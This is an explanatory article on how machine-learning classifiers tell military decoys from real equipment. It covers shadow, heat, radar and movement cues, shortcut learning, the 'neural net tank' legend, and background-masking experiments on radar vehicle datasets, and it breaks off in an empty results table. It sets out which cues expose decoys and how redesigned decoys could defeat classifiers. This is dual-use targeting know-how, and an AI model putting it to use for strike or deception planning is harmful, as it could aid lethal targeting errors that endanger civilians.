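# Shortcut cues in decoy classifiers and how redesigned decoys defeat them

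## What does a decoy classifier do, and what is a shortcut cue?

A military decoy is a dummy that stands in for real equipment so that an enemy counts it, watches it or shoots at it. US doctrine, which Robitaille (2025) quotes, defines a decoy more broadly as an imitation of a person, object or phenomenon that is meant to deceive surveillance devices or mislead whoever evaluates their output. A decoy classifier is a machine-learning model that takes an image or signal of an object and labels the object as real equipment or a decoy.

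A decoy classifier can only tell real equipment from decoys through cues, which are measurable properties that differ between the two, such as the heat of an engine deck or the shadow beside a hull. An opponent who finds out which cue matters can alter the decoy so that this one property looks right, a change called a cue repair. Few researchers have published experiments on decoy classifiers. Most of the open evidence comes from models that tell one vehicle from another, and its relevance to decoys is inferred.

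### Decoys and their uses

Soldiers in the US Civil War set out logs as artillery pieces, and the Allies placed inflatable Sherman tanks in England before the Normandy landings of 1944. In *To Survive, Deceive*, Hémez (2021), a French Army officer, writes that decoys draw fire meant for real targets, waste enemy ammunition, mislead the enemy about the number and location of units, and sometimes lead an enemy to reveal his position by firing. He cites a US Army simulation from the late 1980s in which 28 tanks faced a Soviet tank regiment. The side with decoys lost 18.3 percent fewer tanks and destroyed 4.5 percent more. More than one decoy per real tank brought no further gain, and four per tank could do harm by making the deception more obvious.

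The crudest decoys are outlines painted on the ground. The Washington Times (2024) reported that British military intelligence had identified painted fighter aircraft at Kirovskoe airfield in occupied Crimea and at 12 or more other Russian air bases. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk suggested that the paintings were probably meant to fool one-way attack drones with a simple camera and software that recognises aircraft shapes. Militarnyi's *Russians continue to draw aircraft at airfields* pointed out that at Belbek, another Crimean base, a person comparing the silhouettes with the real MiG-31s next to them notices at once that the painted ones lack shadow and volume.

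Inflatable decoys are three-dimensional and light; Hémez gives a weight of 37 kilograms for one commercial model of a T-80 tank. *Cazas de combate y tanques hinchables "low cost"* (2026), in the Spanish newspaper El Español, reports on a Telegraph investigation that found advertisements for Chinese-made inflatable jets, armoured vehicles and air-defence systems, some of which the sellers claim have matching heat and radio signatures. Mock-ups made of wood or metal panels are heavier and stiffer, and some are mounted on trailers. A dummy tank that imitates the original for several sensors at once cost between €30,000 and €150,000 when Hémez wrote, compared with an estimated €15.9 million for a French Leclerc tank in 2001.

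Other decoys imitate a target's signal, with little visual resemblance to the target. An emitter can reproduce the radio traffic of a headquarters that is somewhere else. The Russian Gerbera and Parodiya drones, made of foam and wood respectively, carry a lens that reflects radar strongly, so they resemble an armed Shahed drone on radar. Maurin (2026), a veteran of the fighting at Pokrovsk who now runs a decoy company, describes them in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. He argues that deception should now target the whole automated chain of sensing, classification and decision, but acknowledges that he is proposing its effect on classifiers and has not observed it.

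### The recognition chain

A sensor on a drone, aircraft or satellite captures an image. A detector searches the image for regions that might hold a target, and a classifier assigns each region a category. A person or an automatic rule then acts on that label. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of work on radar images, divides the task into detection and classification, though in camera systems one network often does both in a single pass.

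The operator's role varies, and outsiders dispute how large it is. In RFE/RL's *Zebra Trucks*, a spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology initiative, insists a human always authorises drone strikes, while some experts suggest the US-made Hornet drone can find and hit targets alone. The Hornet reportedly lets an operator select an object, which software may already have flagged, and then flies the attack itself, so one person could supervise several drones. The operator still decides, but mostly among objects the software has flagged.

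A model can label an object a decoy only if someone makes "decoy" a category. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of tampering with the training data of military object detectors, used a dataset of 1,456 images with three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. A model trained on those classes will label a dummy tank as a tank or some other vehicle, or fail to detect it. To build a decoy classifier, developers have to collect and label images of decoys, then either add a decoy class or train another model that re-examines every object the first one labeled a tank.

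Those images typically come from exercises or from wartime imagery that analysts have checked. The satellite company ICEYE took part in a Danish military test in June 2026 that included metal decoys built to return radar echoes like those of real vehicles. *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* reports that the test gave ICEYE data to refine its recognition models, but gives no figures on how well those models separate decoys from vehicles. The source of the images determines the training distribution, which is the mix of objects, scenes and sensor conditions from which the model learns.

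### The two errors and their costs

A decoy classifier usually produces a score, and its operators set a threshold above which an object counts as real. The decoy rejection rate is the share of decoys that the model labels as decoys. The false rejection rate is the share of real targets that it does not label as real. A higher threshold raises both rates.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an area holds 40 real vehicles and 60 decoys, and that the classifier has a decoy rejection rate of 90 percent and a false rejection rate of 10 percent. It passes 36 real vehicles and 6 decoys, so one aim point in seven is a decoy. If a cue repair then cuts the decoy rejection rate to 20 percent, the classifier passes 36 real vehicles and 48 decoys, so most aim points are decoys. A test on real vehicles alone would not show the fault, because the classifier still passes the same number of them.

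When a classifier accepts a decoy as a real target, the attacker wastes a munition and may reveal whoever fired it. In air defence, the munition can be worth far more than the decoy. Maurin puts the Russian decoy drones below $10,000 each and a Western interceptor at several hundred thousand to several million dollars. A warhead sent at a dummy beside a road or a village also endangers the people there just as one sent at a real tank would, but with no military result. RFE/RL notes that Ukrainian drones have destroyed trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. Geert De Cubber of Belgium's military academy gave RFE/RL the example of a model that learns to recognise military buses and then labels school buses as military too.

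When the model rejects a real target, a launcher or tank survives to be used. This error can also harm civilians, since an armed drone that a defender mistakes for a decoy and lets through still reaches the city. Suspecting a decoy takes time even when the suspicion is correct, and UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, says doubt slows Russian decisions when crews keep moving their decoys. A military can also try to cause false rejections by disguising real targets. In Operation Bertram in 1942, the British put 722 canvas-and-wood canopies over tanks to make them look like three-ton trucks.

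### What the sensors record

A visible-light camera records sunlight reflected by surfaces, which shows their colour, paint texture, seams and outline. Shadows on the ground look dim rather than empty because they still receive some light from the sky. The camera records little without daylight or another light source, and cloud blocks its view.

A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that objects give off because they are warm. The power a surface radiates per unit area is εσT⁴, where T is its absolute temperature, σ is a physical constant and ε, the emissivity, measures how well the material radiates compared with a perfect emitter. A running engine or a sun-warmed roof therefore stands out from cooler ground, day or night. The image also depends on the material, so bare metal and painted metal at the same temperature can look quite different. Robitaille writes that decoys often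 lack a heat pattern consistent or changeable enough to fool advanced thermal sensors, but he gives no measurements of how often.

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses and records their echoes, so it works in darkness and through cloud. Fine detail would normally require a very long antenna. NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?* gives the example of a satellite with a 5-centimetre wavelength, which would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to resolve 10 metres. SAR instead combines many echoes that a short antenna collects as it moves. Brightness in the image depends on shape, roughness and material. Corners between a vertical face and the ground return strong echoes, while smooth surfaces such as calm water reflect the pulse away and look black, as the Alaska Satellite Facility's *Common questions and answers about Synthetic Aperture Radar* explains.

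SAR images contain shadows because the radar looks sideways. A tall object blocks the beam, so the ground behind it returns no echo. Natural Resources Canada's *Radar Image Distortions* says that shadowing increases as the beam strikes the surface more obliquely. According to the University of Twente, ground in optical shadow still reflects weakly, whereas ground in radar shadow returns nothing. On flat ground, the shadow's length is the object's height divided by the tangent of the beam's angle below the horizontal. At 22.5 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow of about 6 metres. A painted outline has no height, so it casts no shadow. This is one reason to expect radar satellites to expose the bombers that Russia painted at Engels air base, as the defence news site TWZ argued they would.

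### Hand-chosen and learned cues

Engineers once picked the cues themselves. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak, Owirka and Netishen, 1993) describes a complete radar system built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Its prescreener looked for bright spots, passing a location on if (x − μ)/σ exceeded a constant K, where x is the amplitude of a pixel cell and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of 80 cells on a surrounding boundary.

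A discriminator then computed three texture measures to separate vehicles from trees and other natural clutter (radar returns from the ground and objects around a target). The first two were the spread of pixel intensities and the share of total power in the brightest 5 percent of pixels, which tends to be large for man-made objects. The third, fractal dimension, measured how tightly the brightest pixels cluster. Novak and colleagues took the 50 brightest pixels in a region, counted the two-by-two boxes needed to cover them, and computed log₂(50 / boxes). A tree needed 41 boxes and scored 0.29, while a house roof needed 21 and scored 1.25.

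Finally, a classifier compared each remaining object with stored radar templates of a tank, an armoured personnel carrier and a howitzer, 72 for each vehicle, and labelled the object clutter if no match reached a correlation of 0.7. False alarms fell from about 30 per square kilometre after the prescreener to 3 after the texture tests and 0.3 after the classifier. The system kept every uncamouflaged vehicle, but its designers had trained it on those vehicles and set its thresholds to keep all of them. Of 162 vehicles under radar camouflage, it kept 82 percent after the prescreener, 75 percent after the texture tests and 70 percent after the classifier. More than half of the loss came at the prescreener, which used only an object's brightness against its surroundings.

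"Clutter" was a reject class in this design, and a decoy class would serve a similar purpose, but the test included no decoys. A dummy whose echoes were bright, concentrated and close to a template would presumably have passed all three stages. The engineers had a written list of cues, each with a formula, so when a vehicle was rejected they could see which step it failed and by how much.

A neural network has no such list. De Cubber told RFE/RL that developers feed it a large number of labelled images and it learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label. This usually gives better accuracy than three texture measures could. But a good test score does not show what the network has learned, and *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) cautions that such a score does not prove the network recognises the vehicle.

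### Shortcut learning

The general name for this problem comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The paper sorts decision rules, meaning any ways of getting from an image to a label, by the data they work on. Most rules fail even on the training data. Overfitted rules work on the training data but fail on new images of the same kind. Shortcuts also work on new images from the training distribution, but fail when the data differ systematically from it. The intended solution still works on those data.

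Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut cues with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network scored well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes elsewhere. It had learned position instead of shape, and nothing in the training pictures showed which of the two mattered. Shortcuts also arise by accident in real data. The same paper describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital.

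A shortcut cue separates the classes in the training data but is not tied to what makes the object real. For example, if every real tank in the training set had recently run its engine and every decoy was cold, the rule "cold means decoy" would pass any test drawn from the same images. In the field, it would reject a real tank that had been parked overnight and accept a dummy with a heater inside.

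Shortcut cues are harder to separate from genuine ones for decoys than for stars and moons. A tank is real because of its engine, armour and gun, but a distant sensor records only their outward effects, each of which someone could in principle imitate. Some effects follow closely from the machinery and are hard to fake, while others merely happened to be present when the pictures were taken. Nobody used the hospital's metal token to try to fool the detector, but a decoy's maker has every reason to look for the cue the classifier depends on, and can then redesign the decoy so that the shortcut fails.

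## Which cues give a decoy away, and what causes each?

Observers recognise decoys by their shadows, seams, heat, surface, radar echo, stillness and surroundings. Each cue has a physical cause and appears only to certain sensors, at certain distances and in certain weather. Real equipment also shows most of these cues at times. Nobody appears to have published how often this happens, but the conditions in which it happens are fairly clear.

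### Missing or wrong shadows

Painted aircraft, such as the MiG-31 outlines at Belbek, are the clearest public case of decoys given away by missing shadows. Business Insider's *More fake aircraft are popping up at Russian bases* (2024) describes images of Belbek, Mozdok, Krymsk and Gvardeyskoye. At all four bases, real aircraft nearby cast shadows and the painted ones did not.

Height causes this cue, and the length of a shadow in sunlight follows the same rule as in radar, with the sun's angle above the horizon in place of the beam's. At Crimea's latitude of about 45 degrees, the noon sun stands at roughly 68 degrees in late June and 22 degrees in late December. An aircraft tail 6 metres high casts a noon shadow of about 2.4 metres in summer and 15 metres in winter. In a satellite image with 3-metre pixels, the winter shadow would be clearly visible, but the summer one might not be.

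Viewing angle can also give away a painted decoy. According to Militarnyi's *Russians painting false airplanes at airfields*, the fighter outlines at Yeysk can fool a satellite only from directly overhead. From 60 degrees off the vertical, a flat picture appears half as long along the line of sight, while a real aircraft shows its flank and a tail rising above the fuselage. The painters at Yeysk began with white silhouettes in the summer of 2023 and then added blue, which gave an impression of volume from overhead.

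How easily a painted decoy is spotted also depends on image resolution. The War Zone's *Tu-95 Decoys Are Being Painted On Russian Air Base's Apron* reports that someone had laid tyres across the finished bomber outline at Engels, as Russian crews do on real bombers. It judges that high-resolution commercial imagery can still distinguish the two, though low-resolution images might not. Africk (2024), in *Russia adds decoys to air bases near Ukraine*, also finds the outlines easy to spot in sharp images and, like Bronk, suspects that they are meant to fool drones with basic cameras. These are judgements by people looking at satellite pictures, and none of them tested a classifier. Africk told Business Insider that several munitions had been used on decoy aircraft, but did not specify whether any of those were painted.

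Real equipment casts no shadow at night, under an overcast sky, or in the shade of trees and buildings, and a vehicle in a pit casts a shorter one. A missing shadow is therefore evidence of a decoy only when other objects in the same image cast shadows.

Solid decoys cast shadows, and an observer can check whether those shadows have the right shape. A low sun projects a vehicle's side profile onto the ground, including the gun barrel and the gap under the hull, so a shadow sometimes shows detail that can't be seen from above. Some commercial decoys are flat panels, and the shadow of an upright panel narrows to a line when the sun shines along its edge.

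### Seams, sagging edges and missing detail

The air pressure that holds an inflatable dummy in shape also rounds edges that would be sharp on armour plate, and the fabric slackens when the air cools or leaks. Wooden and metal mock-ups hold sharp edges better, but their panels can meet where the real vehicle has no joint.

The evidence here is mostly impressions. Hémez writes that the best commercial decoys look realistic up to a distance of 100 metres. The British military broadcaster Forces News showed a dummy Warrior infantry fighting vehicle and remarked that close inspection gave it away.

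Seams are hard to see from a distance. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and 1,920 pixels across covers about 6 centimetres per pixel at 100 metres and 60 centimetres per pixel at a kilometre, so a seam 2 centimetres wide is smaller than a pixel at both distances. A zoom lens would extend the range, but seams become visible to a small drone with a fixed wide lens only in the last seconds of its approach.

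Fabric and odd edges are weak evidence of a dummy, because real vehicles also have weld lines, bolted-on armour, canvas covers and battle damage. Soldiers also cover real equipment on purpose. Forces News pictured a working Warrior behind the false front of a truck, and a Challenger tank disguised as a bridging vehicle. ICEYE has published a radar image of what is probably a Russian submarine under a tarpaulin in Sevastopol.

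### Uniform heat

A running vehicle heats unevenly. Its engine deck and exhaust are hottest, friction warms the tracks and wheels, and firing warms the gun. Only the sun and air warm a dummy without a heat source, so its temperature varies little except between its sunlit and shaded sides.

A tank's mass also makes it cool more slowly than an inflatable decoy, regardless of its engine. A steel plate 20 millimetres thick stores about 75,000 joules per square metre for each degree of warming, while a fabric skin weighing a kilogram per square metre stores perhaps 1,300. If both lose heat to the air at a typical 15 watts per square metre per degree, the plate takes about 80 minutes to lose roughly two-thirds of its excess temperature, and the fabric takes less than two minutes. Thicker armour takes hours. On a clear evening, a tank should therefore stay warmer than the air long after an inflatable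 has cooled to air temperature.

The vehicle's thermal contrast with the ground varies, however. Steel, soil and grass warm and cool at different speeds, so around dawn and dusk a hull can briefly match its background's apparent temperature and almost vanish from a thermal image. Rain evens out surface temperatures, and fog absorbs part of the radiation. From far away, the vehicle may cover only a few pixels, so the hot engine deck blends with the cooler hull.

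A parked tank loses its engine heat within hours and then has little heat contrast of its own. An analyst could in principle calculate how a real vehicle should look in that hour's weather and compare the result with the image. The Norwegian project report *Termisk signatur fra objekt og bakgrunn* ("Thermal signature of object and background") describes models that could help, along with weather records and thermal images from two sites. Its model of natural backgrounds stayed within about 1.7 degrees of the measured temperatures over several days, and its simulation of an M113 armoured personnel carrier agreed well with readings from a real one. That comparison involved a real vehicle, so the method's usefulness against dummies is an inference.

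### Wrong texture or reflectance

Reflectance is the share of incoming energy that a surface reflects, and it varies with wavelength, so two paints that look the same green can differ sharply in the near infrared. Army Study Guide's *Applying recognition factors when camouflaging* describes reflectance, shape, shadow and texture as ways a target contrasts with its background. An object can therefore stand out against one background and blend into another without any change to its surface.

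A dummy at the right temperature can still look too cold in a thermal image if its material has a lower emissivity than the real object's. At 15 degrees Celsius, a surface with an emissivity of 0.8 emits about 39 watts per square metre less than one with 0.9. Cooling the surface by about 8 degrees would cause the same drop, although radiation reflected from the sky and surroundings makes up part of the difference.

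Polarisation, the direction in which light waves vibrate, can also help reveal a decoy. Reflected light vibrates more in some directions than others, by an amount that depends on the surface and the angle. El-Saba (2005), in *Potential application of visible passive imaging polarimetry*, compared painted steel with wood, ceramic and cardboard that had the same paint type, colour and surface structure, and reported that a polarisation camera could help to separate them. Opaque paint keeps much of the visible light from reaching the material beneath, so the differences are probably subtle and dependent on the lighting.

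Paint can also distinguish real vehicles, though it is unrelated to how they work. In Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*, Geert De Cubber explains that Russian vehicles often share camouflage schemes and identifying marks, which recognition models learn along with shape. A dummy in a different green would not match the paint such a model has learned, but neither would a real truck in black-and-white stripes. Mud, snow, dust and fresh paint also change the surface of real vehicles all the time.

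### Wrong radar return

Radar responds to shape and material, including parts that a camera cannot see. *A Multiple Radar Approach for Automatic Target Recognition of Aircraft* (2017) describes the mechanisms using Slicy, a test target built from simple shapes. A flat plate returns the pulse after one bounce, two faces at a right angle after two, and a three-sided corner after three. Edges scatter some of the energy, hollow cylinders trap and return it, and tall parts block the pulse from reaching what is behind them. A tank has dozens of such features. Plain fabric and dry wood let much of the pulse through, so a simple inflatable usually gives a weak echo.

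Total echo strength is still a poor cue, as a rare measurement on a decoy shows. In *VHF/UHF Imagery and RCS Measurements of Ground Targets in Forested Terrain* (2002), Gatesman, Beaudoin and colleagues placed 1/35-scale models of two tanks, a tank decoy and a metal block in a laboratory radar beam. They scaled the wavelength so that the results represented full-sized objects at 234 to 354 megahertz, a band used to see through foliage. The decoy's median return was within about 1 decibel (roughly 25%) of both tanks' returns. The solid metal block, roughly as big as a tank, was 2 to 3 decibels weaker. A single tree trunk returned as much as a tank, and a tank among eight model trees returned hardly more than the trees alone.

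Finer radar images make vehicles easier to tell apart. In *A Multiple Resolution Study of Ka-Band HRR Polarimetric Signature Data* (2000), Giles, Kersey and colleagues put four real tanks on a turntable in front of a 34.5-gigahertz radar and measured how much their images differed. With 6-inch (15-centimetre) resolution and the beam 5 degrees above the horizontal, two runs on the same T-72 differed by 6.0 percent on average, and the T-72 differed from an American M1 by 9.1 percent, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.7. At 24 inches the figures were 5.6 and 6.9 percent, with standard deviations of about 1, so the gap was too small to distinguish from the scatter. The team concluded that only images with resolution finer than 24 inches could separate the tanks. Profiles of echo strength along the line of sight, which lack the second dimension of an image, could not reliably do so even at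 6 inches. The study included no decoys, but exposing a dummy with the right overall size and brightness would presumably take at least comparable detail.

A real tank's echo also varies, though on another day of the same trial, at 15 degrees, two runs with the T-72 left on the turntable differed by only 2.4 percent. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024), which used radar images simulated from three-dimensional models of military vehicles, notes that the models may differ from the vehicles actually imaged, for instance in the direction their movable parts point. Turning the turret changes which corners face the radar.

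ICEYE therefore says that separating decoys from targets takes good images, repeated views from different beam angles and suitable recognition software, though it sells all three. The cue disappears at coarse resolution. In the Associated Press's *Operation False Target*, a Ukrainian air force spokesman describes both incoming armed drones and decoy drones as "just a point on the radar" with a speed, direction and altitude.

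### Stillness and empty surroundings

Most land decoys stay where soldiers put them, although remote-controlled ones exist. Detecting this takes a series of images. Business Insider's pictures of Krymsk show no silhouettes on 11 October 2023 and four on 10 November, and later images could show whether those four ever move. Real equipment also stands still for weeks when it is in reserve, short of fuel or waiting for parts, so immobility is weak evidence of a decoy until it has lasted longer than the unit's normal routine.

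Moving vehicles leave traces on the ground that remain after they have gone. Hémez mentions radar interferometry, which compares the phase of echoes from two radar passes over the same ground. If vehicles disturb the soil between passes, the phase changes along their route, even where the ruts are too small to see. Rain, wind-blown vegetation and ploughing also change the phase, so the method works best on dry, bare ground with little time between passes.

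A real T-80 leaves ruts in soft ground because it weighs more than 40 tonnes, over a thousand times as much as its inflatable copy, which is too light to make them. The tank may leave no ruts on asphalt or frozen ground, and fresh snow hides existing ones.

Hémez adds that a believable position needs some people around it, a location that fits the army's doctrine, and camouflage that is neither missing nor too good. Russian crews broke this kind of consistency at Kirovskoe by landing helicopters on spots where the base had painted fighters, as Synyavskyi and Pohorilov (2024) report in *UK intelligence posts satellite images of Russia's failed attempt*. Forces News' *Unhappy landings* describes this as a repeated mistake. Ukrinform's *Russia applying decoy to save warplanes from Ukrainian strikes* reports British intelligence's observation that the landings also exposed the real aircraft strength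 that Russia was probably trying to hide. However, a real tank hiding alone in a wood may also have no support vehicles or visible crew nearby.

### How people judge real and dummy tanks

Researchers in Finland tested how well people separate real tanks from dummies in photographs. They recruited 28 people aged 18 to 56, most of them officers, civilian staff or conscripts of the Finnish Defence Forces. Experts helped choose nine pictures of real tanks and nine of dummies from the internet. The researchers also made versions with a camouflage pattern blended into each tank at 40 percent strength.

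Eight participants took a speed test in which they pressed a key for real tanks but not for fakes in some blocks, and did the reverse in others. Each test block had 50 pictures, 40 of which required a key press. The researchers scored sensitivity as d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate), where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. A person who guesses scores zero.

People were more sensitive to real tanks than to fakes, and they responded to fakes more slowly and with more errors. Camouflage also slowed their responses, but it changed neither sensitivity nor the error rate. Another 20 participants wore an eye tracker and looked at each picture for six seconds before calling it real or fake. When the tank was fake, they spent more of that time looking at the tank itself and switched less often between tank and background.

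The researchers attribute the difficulty to the fakes' lack of detail and rough contours. That is consistent with seams and edges acting as cues, but the eye tracker recorded only whether people looked at the tank or the background, so it could not show which details they used. The study was also small, with eight people and 18 photographs. Participants saw the same photographs repeatedly over 50 trials and could have learned them. The real and fake tanks also came from different photographs, so lighting, distance or setting may have helped or hindered participants.

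### Cues that follow from function and cues that do not

A tank must be heavy to carry armour, burn fuel to move, and move to be useful. As a result, its engine gives off heat, its thick steel cools slowly, it leaves ruts, and it changes position. Decoys can imitate these effects, and some sellers of inflatables claim to imitate the heat. But the reasons real tanks produce them will not change with the next batch of decoys.

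Seams, a particular shade of paint and the white silhouettes at Mozdok and Krymsk are incidental cues. They result from how one workshop or paint crew did its job, and another may do it differently. Photography can also create incidental cues, such as when someone always photographs the dummies at noon on the same training ground. A classifier could use any of these cues successfully until the supplier or photographer changed. Shadow and radar echo are intermediate cases. A shadow proves that an object has height, which rules out painted decoys but little else. An echo depends partly on the steel and cavities of a working vehicle and partly on features that any metal shape could have.

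Even a functional cue, such as engine heat, is stronger evidence when present than when absent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 percent of real tanks and 2 percent of decoys show a hot engine deck. Seeing a hot deck then multiplies the odds that the object is real by 15. Seeing a cold deck, which 70 percent of the tanks and 98 percent of the decoys show, multiplies the odds that it is a decoy by only 1.4. A rule that treats every cold vehicle as a decoy would reject 70 percent of the real tanks.

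In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that a neural network aboard its mid-range strike drones compares an object's geometry, surface characteristics and engine heat to distinguish decoys from combat equipment (Konyk, *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics*). *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) lists the cues as geometry, surface texture and thermal signatures. Of these cues, only engine heat follows directly from function. Measuring it requires a thermal camera, but Konyk mentions only "optical cameras", in connection with navigation.

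The ministry has an interest in persuading Russia that its dummies are useless, and it gave no error rates. It also did not say how much weight the network puts on each cue, or how the network classifies a real launcher parked with its engine cold.

| Cue | Physical cause | Where it shows best | When real equipment shows it too | Tie to reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong shadow | Object has no height or the wrong profile | Sharp camera images under a low sun; radar seen from the side | Overcast, night, shade, vehicle in a pit | Height only; exposes painted outlines |
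| Seams, sagging edges | Fabric under air pressure; panel joints | Cameras at close range or with strong zoom | Canvas covers, added armour, damage, disguise | Incidental to how the decoy was made |
| Uniform heat | No engine or friction; little mass to store heat | Thermal cameras, clear evenings, away from dawn and dusk crossover | Parked for hours, rain | Function: engine and mass |
| Wrong texture or reflectance | Different paint or material | Cameras at close range; near-infrared or polarisation sensors | Mud, snow, dust, new paint schemes | Mostly incidental |
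| Wrong radar return | Missing metal, corners and cavities | Radar images finer than about 60 centimetres, from several angles | Turned turret, new viewing angle, nearby trees | Partly function, partly shape |
| No movement | Nothing drives the object | Repeated images over days or weeks | Reserve, repair, lack of fuel | Function: mobility |
| No tracks, crew or support vehicles | Little weight; nobody operates the object | Overhead images of soft ground; radar interferometry on dry, bare soil | Asphalt, frost, fresh snow, a lone hidden vehicle | Function for ruts and crew; incidental for the site |

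## What evidence shows that target classifiers rely on shortcut cues?

The best-known example of a network learning the wrong cue is a story about tanks, which Hubert Dreyfus, a prominent critic of AI research, and Stuart Dreyfus told in a 1992 article. In their account, the US Army trained an early neural network to spot tanks half hidden in a wood. The network correctly sorted the training photographs and others the researchers had held back, but it failed on a new set from the same wood. Someone then noticed that the army had photographed the tanks on a sunny day and the empty wood on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

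One version of the story, which N. Katherine Hayles told in 2006 and called "perhaps apocryphal", is about decoys. In her account, the army trained a network on photographs to tell real tanks from plywood cut-outs. It separated them perfectly until the testers showed it real and pretend tanks in the same landscape. Again, the two sets of pictures came from different days, one overcast and one clear.

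### Where the tank story comes from

Nobody has found a report of the experiment. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects versions of the story from the 1990s to 2017, shows that almost every detail changes between tellings. The tanks are American, Soviet or plywood, and the cue is brightness, shadows, time of day or trees. In the version the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky told in 2011, someone had developed two rolls of film differently. One person remembers hearing the story in 1984 with pigeons in place of the network.

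In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the blogger Jeff Kaufman points out that the 1992 article called the story a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story almost word for word in a 1992 book but left out that word. Neither text cites a source.

The story may have begun with a question from an audience. Edward Fredkin, who worked on computer vision in the 1960s, wrote in a 2013 email that he had attended a talk in Los Angeles about a network that detected tanks. Afterwards, he suggested that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones, but he did not claim that anyone had checked.

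The essay suggests that the speakers were Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall's team at Philco-Ford, who in 1964 published work on finding tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal recalled in 1991 that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The team also filtered its pictures to keep edges and remove overall brightness, so brightness alone could hardly explain its results. The link between Fredkin's question and this team is conjecture, but no better candidate has turned up.

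The tank story is therefore not evidence about tank classifiers. The essay also argues that people exaggerate the problem the story illustrates, and that if such failures were common, they would cite real examples instead of a fictional one. Developers now routinely standardise brightness and randomly lighten or darken training pictures, which makes this exact failure unlikely. The essay's main example of a real effect is a 2011 study by Torralba and Efros, in which a car recogniser's accuracy fell from 57 to 36 percent when they moved it from one photograph collection to another. The loss was large, but the recogniser still worked to some extent. Radar researchers have documented a stronger case with military vehicles.

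### Hiding the vehicle in radar images

Most of this evidence comes from MSTAR, a set of radar images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory and DARPA released in the late 1990s. It covers ten vehicles, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a bulldozer and a truck, at a resolution of about 30 centimetres. In the standard test, a network trains on images taken with the radar beam 17 degrees below the horizontal and classifies images taken at 15 degrees. Modern networks get about 99 percent right. All the vehicles stood on flat grassland, though, and the ground around a given vehicle often looks similar in the training and test images.

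A masking control can show how much the ground around a vehicle matters by hiding part of each image and measuring the remaining accuracy. For *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, a preprint with public code, Mousa Shaya centred a square on each vehicle and trained separate copies of ConvNeXt-Small on whole images, images with the square blacked out, and images showing only the square.

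Shaya took several precautions against misleading results. The square was the same size for every vehicle, so it could not reveal which ones were large. Shaya hid the same region in training and test images, so the network had already trained on images with the black area. Shaya also ran each experiment three times from different random starting points and averaged the scores.

The network scored 99.1 percent on whole MSTAR images. A network trained only on the 16-pixel frame around the edge of each image, with the 96-pixel-wide square inside it blacked out, still scored 73.3 percent, while guessing among ten vehicles would give 10 percent. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 80.6 percent on whole images and 61.8 percent on the frames, so the effect does not depend on one large model.

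Some of the remaining accuracy could come from the vehicle's shadow. At 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 metres high casts a radar shadow about 9 metres long, and the far end may fall outside the square. But a smaller square of 64 pixels, which leaves more of the shadow visible, gave 74.9 percent accuracy, hardly more than the large one, so most of the information probably comes from the ground.

MSTAR is old and has little variety of terrain, so Shaya repeated the test on ATRNet-STAR, a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle models in five scenes. Its creators had criticised MSTAR for the link between vehicles and their backgrounds. The network scored 90.8 percent on whole images and 63.3 percent with the vehicle hidden, while guessing would give 2.5 percent. To check whether the vehicle's position in the image revealed its model, Shaya also trained a network on only the outline of the visible area.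 It scored 5.2 percent, so position explains little of the 63.3 percent.

The standard ATRNet-STAR test randomly assigns 70 percent of the images to training and the rest to testing. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, and that a random split puts some in both sets. By that reasoning, a network could score well by recognising a patch of ground it saw in training, which would be a shortcut because the patch carries no information about the vehicle.

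### Moving to new ground

Shaya next trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. The network that saw whole images was 96.8 percent accurate on held-out images of the training scenes but only 22.8 percent accurate on the new scenes. The network that saw only the square around the vehicle reached 30.8 percent on the new scenes and did better than the whole-image network in all three. The background had helped on familiar scenes, but it lowered accuracy on the new ones by 8 percentage points.

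Removing the background outside the square recovered only a small part of the loss. The network that saw only the square still fell from 94.7 percent on the training scenes to 30.8 percent. One reason may be that about two-thirds of the square was still not vehicle, since the square was 80 pixels wide and the box around a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45 pixels. The training images also lacked variety, with 29 of the 40 vehicle types appearing only on sandstone. The experiment therefore shows that the background misled the network, but not that it was the main reason the network failed.

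Pretraining on many radar images does not necessarily make a network pay more attention to the vehicle. Shaya tested SARATR-X, which its developers pretrained on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of each image and making the network fill them in. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2 percent on MSTAR and 67.5 percent on ATRNet-STAR, 4 to 6 points more than ConvNeXt. The two scored almost the same on whole images, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference.

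| Test | Guessing | ConvNeXt: whole image | ConvNeXt: vehicle hidden | ConvNeXt: square around vehicle only | SARATR-X: whole image | SARATR-X: vehicle hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
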